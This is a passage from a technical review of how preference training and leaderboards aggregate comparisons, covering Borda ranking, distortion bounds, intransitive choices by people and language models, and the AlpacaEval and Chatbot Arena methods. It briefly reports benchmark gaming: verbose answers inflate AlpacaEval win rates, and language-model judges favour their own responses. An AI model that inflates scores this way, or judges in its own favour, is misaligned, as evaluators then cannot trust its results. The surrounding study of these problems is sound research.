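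Caution suits this problem because the disputed replies are mostly harmful. It could be the wrong policy for the Pell Grant, where some people gain a little from one choice and others gain a lot from the opposite choice. A rule that marks down disputed responses treats both cases the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only how the reward models scored ready-made replies, and did not train a chatbot on those scores.

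### What one label per rater cannot reveal

No statistical method can always recover average utility from such labels, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. Suppose raters always choose the response they like better, and 60 per cent prefer A by one unit. A has the higher average utility if the rest prefer B by one unit, but B does if they prefer it by two. Both populations produce the same labels, so any method must be wrong about one of them.

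Noisy choices provide some information about how strongly raters prefer one response to another, but not about which raters hold which view. If half the raters give responses a, b and c scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2, every pooled choice probability is one half. Indifferent raters would produce the same probabilities, and so the same data if each person labels only one pair.

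Two linked labels from each person would separate these populations. A polarised rater who picks a over b also picks b over c 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an indifferent one. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that, in general, pairwise labels alone cannot identify the distribution of rater types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Researchers who fit mixtures of rater types to pairwise data must therefore make further assumptions about those types.

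### How much average utility the methods can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of this missing information. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses by a personal Bradley–Terry model,

P(user prefers y to y′) = σ(k · (u(y) − u(y′))).

The constant k is the same for everyone and equals the largest score gap any user can have. Gölz and colleagues call it β, which elsewhere denotes the weight of the KL penalty. They consider one prompt at a time and assume unlimited comparisons and a language model that can produce any distribution of responses.

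The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 3 means the method may achieve only a third of the best possible average utility. When there is a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, the method is compared with the best model within the same limit.

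If each user labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

once the number of responses is large. D(k) is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope from 0 to k, so it measures how much the curve flattens.

The proof constructs a population whose preference labels don't reveal the best response. With k = 6, let 2.9 per cent of users have a utility of 1 for a special response and 0 for all others. The remaining users have a utility of 0.01 for every ordinary response and 0 for the special one. These proportions make every pooled win probability one half, so a method can find the special response only by luck, even though its average utility is 0.029, about three times that of any other response.

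Nash learning, which looks for a language model that no opponent beats, achieves this bound exactly. The Nash solution wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted opponent, including the model with the highest average utility. Because two straight lines enclose the relevant stretch of the logistic curve, this win rate implies that the Nash solution's average utility is at least 1/D(k) of the highest.

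RLHF without a KL limit always produces the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues have to apply the same conversion twice for Borda, once for the winner and once for the best response, so their guarantee is the square of D(k).

| Largest score gap, k | Most one-sided individual choice | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
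| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst-case distortion of RLHF lies between the values in the two right-hand columns. It is strictly higher than that of Nash learning whenever there are at least three responses, and for large k it is at least about k, twice the Nash figure. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF under these assumptions.

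A KL limit makes RLHF's worst-case distortion far larger, and that distortion grows exponentially in k. Suppose k = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Two users in 10,000 have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. Response c beats both others almost always, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because of the minority. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the fit ranks b above a.

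Suppose the reference model produces a and b equally often and c almost never. A moderate KL limit then allows any mix of a and b but keeps c rare. RLHF chooses b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, over a, which has an average of 0.1. As the reference model's probability of c approaches zero, the distortion approaches 500. Nash learning would stay within a factor of 5. If the data come from a fixed distribution of pairs, rather than from two independent draws, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for a given k.

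This example needs extreme data, in which response c appears about 21,000 times as often as a or b in the comparisons even though the reference model hardly ever produces it. Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential failure when the comparisons come from the reference model itself, but they leave that case open. The distortion also depends on where zero utility is set. If every response gave every user a utility of at least 0.5, no method could have a distortion above 2. The bounds are better evidence of how the methods' guarantees rank than of how large the losses are in practice.

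### Borda ranking as a deliberate choice

A defender of current practice can accept the Borda theorem but deny that it describes a fault. Societies often aggregate preferences without measuring their intensity, and most people did prefer A to B. A rule that weighted preferences by intensity would favor people who held, or claimed to hold, the most extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

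Borda ranking can also find sensible compromises. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank a first, b second and c last, while 40 per cent rank b first, c second and a last. Response a wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and b wins 70 per cent, so Borda ranks b first. Every rater ranks b first or second, whereas 40 per cent rank a last.

Even if Borda's choice is defensible, it goes against majority rule here, since option a beats both of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such cases among the known failures that preference training inherits from Borda. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then just that one person, so the result doesn't show that RLHF respects majorities in the population.

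The result also depends on including c, which nobody ranks first. Without c, a wins 60 per cent of comparisons with b and takes first place. The developer's sampling procedure determines the list of candidates here, whereas in an election the list is fixed. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who likes a best and b second can help a by choosing c over b.

These are reasons for developers to decide openly whether to use Borda ranking, who the raters are, and which responses they compare. The rule is defensible when people have similar stakes in the result, but it doesn't justify the common practice of reading a reward model's score as the average benefit to users. The Pell Grant example shows how far that score and the average benefit can differ.

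A chatbot that knows something about its users can also avoid choosing one winner for everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single system whose responses depend on which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to. With unlimited data, it achieves the bound D(k) within every group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit permits it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

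They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person for training. The groups reflected age, coffee expertise and other characteristics. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so learning one policy for the whole population was worse for that group than choosing at random. The simulated raters always followed their ratings, which corresponds to an infinite k. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, so the losses were much smaller than its worst case allows.

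### When the hidden context is a fact

The appeal to social choice does not work when raters share the same tastes and their labels vary because events in the world vary. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) studies a language model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. For each action, the model assigns probabilities to a list of possible outcomes. A judge who knows the actual outcome compares two outcomes from the list and picks the one closer to it. The actual outcome is the hidden context, because it determines the label but the language model never receives it.

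Shi and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula with the model's own probabilities as the strengths, so training raises p(winner)/(p(winner) + p(loser)). This can give probability to outcomes that never happen. Suppose a pushed block stops at the left end of a table half the time and at the right end half the time, and a judge picks whichever of two predictions is closer to where it stopped. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", left wins if the block went left, and middle wins if it went right. Every pair splits evenly, so the best fit gives left, middle and right a probability of one third each, even though the block never stops in the middle.

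The pooled labels satisfy the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The mistake is to read a score for winning comparisons as the probability that an outcome occurs. Someone who knows the judge's rule can work out the true probabilities from the same labels. Left beats middle exactly when the outcome is at the left end, so left's true probability equals its win rate against middle, which is one half. The same holds for right, so the middle has probability zero.

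In the experiment, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was not supposed to touch. Each push had 12 possible outcomes, whose exact frequencies came from 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. Shi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on known frequencies until it could estimate the probability of a hazard on new layouts to an accuracy of 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons from the truthful judge.

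With the amount of feedback Shi and colleagues had planned, Bradley–Terry training raised the probability on outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced from 0.8 per cent to 39 per cent in one run and 43 per cent in another. Training with a likelihood that includes the judge's rule left that probability at about half a per cent. More comparisons did not help the Bradley–Terry version, because it was approaching its own optimum. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that this optimum puts 37.9 per cent on such outcomes.

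This extends the Borda theorem from the order of the scores to their values and shows how much the order depends on which pairs are chosen. The candidates came mostly from the model's own predictions. In 107 of 153 test conditions, the optimal order differed from the ordinary Borda order.

The practical loss was smaller than the shift in probability. With the original safety threshold, the robot wrongly refused about 13 per cent of pushes, up from 1.7 per cent. If a success gains 100 points and a hazard loses 300, the Bradley–Terry version scored about 3 points less per decision than the version that used the judge's rule. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but this required the true frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that had fallen off the table but was still on it. Without them, the excess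 probability on outcomes that did not occur was still about 29 percentage points, but the average loss fell below one point.

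## Repeated comparisons by people and by language models

Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model in several ways in theory, but whether they do in practice depends on how people and language models choose when they face the same comparison many times. The triangle test that Wills and colleagues describe needs very precise probabilities, so psychologists have mostly tested two weaker conditions. Both apply to three options where x beats y, and y beats z, at least half the time.

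Weak stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the more one-sided of the other two results:

P(x beats z) ≥ max(P(x beats y), P(y beats z)).

The Bradley–Terry model implies both, because the score gap between x and z is the sum of two gaps that are zero or more. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, points out that any model in which the probability of winning rises with the difference between two scores, including Thurstone's, also implies both. The judge who errs one time in ten on every pair satisfies both conditions but doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, because that judge breaks the rule that odds multiply. A violation is therefore evidence against a whole family of single-score models, but satisfying both conditions is only weak evidence for the Bradley–Terry formula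 in particular.

One label per pair cannot show whether a given triple satisfies weak or strong stochastic transitivity, because both are conditions on probabilities and a label is a single draw. A judge who flips coins produces a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. A judge who satisfies weak stochastic transitivity can produce a cycle half the time, if x always beats y, y always beats z, and x against z is a toss-up. Strong stochastic transitivity limits the average rate of cycles to 25 per cent when judgements are independent. A higher rate over many triples would therefore be evidence against it, but a lower rate would not confirm it.

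### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to produce a cycle of preferences. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so gambles with neighbouring odds looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore this small difference and choose the higher payoff when comparing neighbours, but to choose the better odds when comparing the two extremes.

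He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The right-hand columns give the first participant's choices.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Chosen over b | Chosen over c | Chosen over d | Chosen over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
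| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | – | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | – | – | 80% | 60% |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | – | – | – | 85% |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | – | – | – | – |

This person usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but chose e over a 17 times out of 20. Multiplying the odds along the chain puts the probability of choosing a over e at 99.7 per cent. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violations were significant for five of them by his test.

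In a second experiment, 15 students selected from a group of 36 chose between college applicants with different scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Their choices formed cycles in about 31 per cent of triples. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and one who saw the record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

Tversky selected both the people and the options, and he said he was not asking whether preferences are transitive in general. His results show that cycles can occur when options differ on two or more dimensions and people attend to different dimensions in different comparisons. Responses to a prompt also differ on several dimensions, such as accuracy and length, but unlike Tversky's options, they are not designed to produce cycles.

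### Preferences that vary but never cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that a person's repeated choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. They imagine an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to the last class the adviser taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her choices form a cycle in which she picks each place over the next one two thirds of the time, even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

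If a person draws a consistent ranking at random for each choice, the probabilities must satisfy

P(x beats y) + P(y beats z) − P(x beats z) ≤ 1

for every triple. This is the same limit that applies to a pool of raters. It permits the adviser's cycle, but it rules out some patterns that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. For example, someone who chooses x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time each must choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time, so a figure of 70 per cent would violate it.

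Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent of the time, so under the inequalities he or she should have chosen a over e at least 30 per cent of the time. The participant did so only 15 per cent of the time, but with only 20 repeats, chance could explain the shortfall. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, only one of the eight participants violated them significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student.

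Their results also show that counting cycles is a poor test. Each set of choices contained 200 triples. The two sets that failed had 29 and 46 cycles, while some that passed had as many as 55, about the number coin flips would produce.

This reply defends the participants' consistency, not the Bradley–Terry model. No single set of scores describes the adviser's choices or the first participant's. Each gamble won between 46 and 54 per cent of the first participant's comparisons, so the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are almost equal and predict win rates between 44 and 56 per cent for every pair. The actual choices differ from these predictions by a chi-squared statistic of about 48 with six degrees of freedom. If the 20 repeats were independent, chance would produce a misfit that large less than once in ten million tries.

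A person's repeated choices may not be independent. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) describes the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues as assuming that a person draws a new ranking at random for each choice, but a person might keep the same ranking for a whole session.

Later evidence on gambles is mixed. According to *Risky decision making*, recent replications of Tversky's experiment did not reproduce his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed new lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they allowed for random variation in transitive preferences. So cycles in human choice are probably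 real but uncommon, unless someone picks the options to produce them.

### How consistently people judge responses

Some of the noise in preference labels comes from raters who judge the same pair differently on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of language model responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent on pairs where they had called one response only slightly better, as any model in which choices depend on the gap between two responses' scores would predict.

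This figure limits how well any reward model can predict people's choices. If a person favours one response with probability p on both occasions, and answers of "about the same" are ignored, the two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. If p were 0.8 for every pair, a perfect reward model would match 80 per cent of choices. If some pairs had a certain winner and the rest were coin flips, it would match only 68 per cent. Noise of this size could largely explain why Bradley–Terry reward models match about 70 per cent of human labels. The sample is small, though, and people may judge other tasks more consistently.

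Agreement between different people is often about as high. *TaP* (2025) reports that three doctoral students agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs, and cites a range of 60 to 75 per cent for comparison. Language models that labelled the same kind of data agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. A dataset labelled by language models can therefore appear much less noisy than one labelled by people without being closer to what people want.

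The highest agreement figures partly reflect how researchers clean their data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements for each pair and released about 40,000 pairs. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they first kept only the three judgements of each pair that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those three differed too much. If five raters chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so the three judgements kept would agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on the actual six-level scale, but the figure still overstates agreement between raters. The filtering also removes many of the disputed pairs needed to test a model of choice probabilities.

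*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) instead keeps the disagreement between raters. It reports 25 judgements on each of ten response pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. Raters disagreed much more on some pairs than on others, and on some pairs their judgements were spread almost evenly over all the answers. With 25 judgements per pair, the triangle test would easily detect a cycle at 0.8 among any three responses whose pairs all appear in the data, because the cycle's curl of 4.16 would have a standard error of about 0.9.

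These agreement figures do not show whether people's preferences among responses form cycles. The pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *TaP* come from prompts with two responses each, so they cannot contain a cycle. Direct evidence would require at least three responses per prompt and many judgements of every pair.

### Whether a reward model's probabilities match the labels

The agreement figures also don't show whether reward models are calibrated. If a reward model is calibrated, people choose the first response in 70 per cent of the pairs where the model gives it a probability of 0.7. One label per pair is enough to check this, because we can group pairs with similar predictions. A group of a thousand pairs would give the true frequency to within about three percentage points. *Artificial Hivemind* compares reward models' scores with human ratings by rank correlation, which tests the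 order of the scores but not the probabilities they imply.

A fitted Bradley–Terry model can be perfectly calibrated even if the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. Suppose people usually prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the fitted model gives each pair a probability of 0.5. If the responses in each pair appear in random order, the first one wins half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about every pair. Only repeated judgements of the same pair would reveal the error.

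Few datasets include those repeated comparisons in a usable form. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to match rewards to the share of raters who favour each response. One of its four datasets uses the outputs of several reward models in place of human ratings. In another, most comparisons in the original data were labelled by only one person.

### A test on seven language models

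Researchers can have a language model repeat a comparison as often as they like, at little cost. The results are evidence only about language models, not about people. They still matter for preference training because language models now supply many of the labels. They also matter for benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, where language model judges can produce cycles among the models they rank.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice (dilemmas from the online Moral Machine experiment), which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in a task repeatedly, under four versions of the prompt and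 with the items in both orders, labeled with random letters.

The test statistic measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues rank the items by Borda score and go through every triple i, j, k in that order. The deficit of a triple is

max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0),

where p_ij is the share of comparisons that i won against j. If i beats j 80 per cent of the time, j beats k 70 per cent and i beats k only 60 per cent, the deficit is 0.2. The statistic is the average over all triples.

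Sampling noise produces some deficit even when a single set of scores is correct, so the statistic needs a null model. Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference in their Borda scores. They require only that the curve never decreases, which avoids assuming the logistic function. They then use the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of comparisons as the real one, and check how often the simulated deficit is as large as the observed one.

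For every model and task in the published results, the observed deficit was significantly larger than the null model predicts, even within a single prompt wording and option order. Changes of wording and a bias towards the first option therefore cannot explain the violations. The violations varied greatly in size: the average excess was a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

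Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices if the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every item. The condition matters because a judge can have a clear ranking and still violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a judge might pick a over b and b over c nine times in ten, but pick a over c only seven times in ten because a and c are hard to compare. True cycles are harder to reconcile with a single ordering, and the researchers also found some. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

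The null model also only approximates the single-score family, because a given score gap corresponds to the same Borda gap everywhere only if the items' scores are fairly close together. The exact significance levels are therefore less reliable than the larger excesses.

### Several orderings in one language model

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues apply the idea of varying but consistent preferences to language models. In their mixture model, each comparison first selects one of up to five sets of scores at random. Under set k, item i then beats item j with probability

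α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk),

where θ_ik is the score of item i in set k, and α_k is the chance that the choice is a coin flip. The coin flips are a useful addition in their own right. With α = 0.2 and very large score gaps, one set of scores reproduces the judge who slips one time in ten, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot do.

A mixture of five sets has 254 free numbers and a single Bradley–Terry model has 49, so the mixture would fit the same data better even if it were wrong. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, predicted their win rates from the remaining data, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture usually predicted these win rates at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

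The table compares the size of the violations on those two tasks with the effective number of orderings in the fitted mixture. Two orderings count as 2 if they are equally common and as less than 2 otherwise. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| Model | Excess deficit, moral dilemmas | Effective orderings | Excess deficit, half-lives | Effective orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
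| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 4.89 | 0.021 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026 | 3.86 | 0.019 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 1.93 | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 2.43 | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 2.81* | 0.055 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 2.85 | – | 2.97* |

The mixture does not account for all the violations. OLMo had by far the largest excess on half-lives, yet its fit had only one ordering, and a single ordering in this model cannot violate strong stochastic transitivity. Both Gemma models show the same mismatch on half-lives. These violations must have another cause, such as pairs that are unusually hard to compare.

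The number of orderings is also uncertain. Four of the 29 fits, including two on jokes, produced convergence warnings. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five, so estimates close to the limit of five are doubtful. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture of orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

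Several orderings do not necessarily represent several sets of values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so the most likely explanation is that the model's knowledge is unreliable.

For the moral dilemmas, the researchers also fitted the mixture to human votes from the original Moral Machine experiment and found three orderings, weighted 59, 26 and 15 per cent. The most common spares children and pregnant women, and the second sacrifices them to spare law-abiding, high-status people. Because the votes come from many people, the orderings may reflect disagreement between groups rather than individuals switching between orderings. Each language model's choices, however, all come from one fixed network. The published transitivity tests cover only the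 language models.

### Film preferences with fewer cycles than expected

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Jee and Shaw asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred. Each model made 20,000 comparisons among 200 films, which averages about one per possible pair, but the design favoured closely matched and highly ranked films. Among triples of films whose three pairs all appeared in the data, between 3.8 and 12.7 per cent formed cycles, depending on the model. Coin flips would give 25 per cent, and simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores gave 16.1 to 19.9 per cent.

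Jee and Shaw conclude that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which makes the model a cautious way to rank the films. But the choices still depart from the model, because they contain fewer cycles and random reversals than the fitted scores imply. This is probably because the researchers set the temperature to 0, so each language model always returns its most probable answer. That setting turns a 60 per cent preference into a near certainty and removes most of the randomness that the formula describes. Chawla and colleagues sampled at each language model's default temperature and tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

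The fitted scores predicted 68.9 to 83.0 per cent of each model's choices on pairs that Jee and Shaw had held out. This was 82 to 90 per cent of the highest accuracy possible given each model's consistency. For the model with the lowest accuracy, that maximum was therefore at most 84 per cent (0.689/0.82). Yet when Jee and Shaw presented a sample of pairs ten times each, every model gave its usual answer at least 96 per cent of the time on average. The answers in the main data were evidently less stable, perhaps because so many of the films were closely matched, so some of the recorded cycles may be noise.

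Comparing jokes, cities or films also differs from labeling preference data, where a language model compares responses to a prompt. The closest evidence comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who checked PairRM and found very few cycles.

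## Benchmarks that report win rates: AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

Developers usually want to know which language model is better overall, and AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena calculate this differently. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare the responses of each language model being tested with those of one fixed baseline, and reports the win rate. Chatbot Arena collects visitors' votes on many different pairings and fits one Bradley–Terry score to each language model. Both rank language models rather than individual responses, and a judge's choices between responses can follow the Bradley–Terry model even if the resulting win rates between language models do not.

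### AlpacaEval's win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people asked an early chatbot called Alpaca. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) describes how the win rate is calculated. The tested model and the anchor, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two responses in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities, so the calculation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

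This figure was easy to manipulate because the judge favoured long responses. When Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3 per cent of comparisons against its own ordinary responses, compared with 22.9 per cent when they prompted it to be concise.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. For model m, anchor b and instruction x, they fit the log-odds of a win as

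θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x,

where ΔL is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, φ is the effect of length for this model, and γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. They then set the length term to zero, convert the log-odds back to probabilities and average over the instructions. Suppose the model terms add up to −0.5, φ is 1, and a response is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's. The predicted win probability is 0.57 with the length term and 0.38 without it.

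The regression uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a separate score θ_m + ψ_m·γ_x for each model on each instruction. Dubois and colleagues fit each model's terms separately and keep the instruction difficulties γ_x fixed, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier results. They also penalise large values of the length coefficient φ. Otherwise a developer could truncate responses that would lose anyway, and the regression would attribute those losses to length.

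With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent across the two instructions. An older version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the anchor's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and gained 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it also removes credit for responses that were better because they covered more.

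AlpacaEval still ranks models by length-controlled win rate, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), and Tatsu Lab still recommends GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in the benchmark's software, *alpaca-eval*. GPT-4 Turbo is also the anchor, the model whose responses all others are compared with. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that language model judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than people do. If GPT-4 Turbo has this bias, every other model's win rate is lower as a result, but the ranking would change only if some models write more like GPT-4 Turbo than others do.

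The choice of judge can also determine which model wins a close comparison. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports several AlpacaEval comparisons, each run ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash above the smaller Flash-Lite in nine of the ten runs, while Claude Haiku never did. A Gemini judge reversed its ranking of two Llama models in four of ten runs, although the models and their responses had not changed.

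### Chatbot Arena's scores

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. The site opened in 2023 and adopted the Bradley–Terry model that December.

Arena fits one score to each language model by maximum likelihood, as Bradley did for each version of a food in his taste test. It then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, as in chess ratings. A 100-point lead therefore means a 64 per cent chance of winning.

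The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, and has also suggested dropping ties (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). If model A wins 50 battles against model B, loses 20 and ties 30, counting ties as half-wins gives A a lead of 108 points, while dropping them gives it a lead of 159. Researchers also disagree about how to treat votes that both responses are bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves these votes out of its analysis of Arena's data, while other arenas count them as ties.

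Differences at the top are usually small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the software behind the leaderboards, gives an example from public votes in which the first model scored 1,124 and the tenth scored 1,061. With this 63-point lead, the first would beat the tenth 59 per cent of the time. Arena therefore shows a range of possible ranks beside each position. It calculates a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Among these ten models, the second-placed one could rank anywhere from second to sixth.

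Chatbot Arena also adjusts for presentation. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, added variables to the regression for the differences between the two responses in length and in the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which makes a similar adjustment for the French arena Compar:IA, warns that the adjusted score "should not be read as pure skill".

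According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, then reweights the votes to compensate. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena also began in July to supplement voters with a ranking by reward models trained on millions of its votes.

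### A Bradley–Terry judge of responses need not be one of models

Chatbot Arena's formula assumes that win rates between language models follow the Bradley–Terry model. They might not, even if every voter judged every pair of responses by the same Bradley–Terry scores. A language model's win rate is an average over prompts, and averaging probabilities doesn't preserve the Bradley–Terry rule that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

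Suppose three language models answer two equally common prompts, and each model always gives the same response to a given prompt. The three models' responses score 3, 0 and 0 on the first prompt, and 0, 0 and −3 on the second.

| Contest | First prompt | Second prompt | Average | Bradley–Terry fit to the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 beats model 2 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.726 | 0.765 |
| Model 2 beats model 3 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.726 | 0.765 |
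| Model 1 beats model 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.914 |

A win probability of 0.726 means odds of 2.65. If the three models' win rates followed Bradley–Terry, the first would beat the third at odds of 2.65², or about 7, which means winning 88 per cent of the time. It actually wins 95 per cent of the time. The last column shows the best Bradley–Terry fit when all three pairings are equally common. Each of its win probabilities is off by about four percentage points.

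Pooling comparisons across prompts has the same effect as pooling preferences across raters, so the earlier results apply here too. If three kinds of prompt replace the three groups of raters whose preferences formed a cycle, the language models form the same cycle. A violation of the Bradley–Terry model on a leaderboard is therefore not evidence that anyone's judgements of responses violate it.

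### Rankings that change with the anchor

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much AlpacaEval's ranking depends on using GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor. They took 20 models that appear on both leaderboards, had a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare every pair on AlpacaEval's instructions, and used each model in turn as the anchor. Only 20 per cent of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings placed 61 per cent of the models in the same position.

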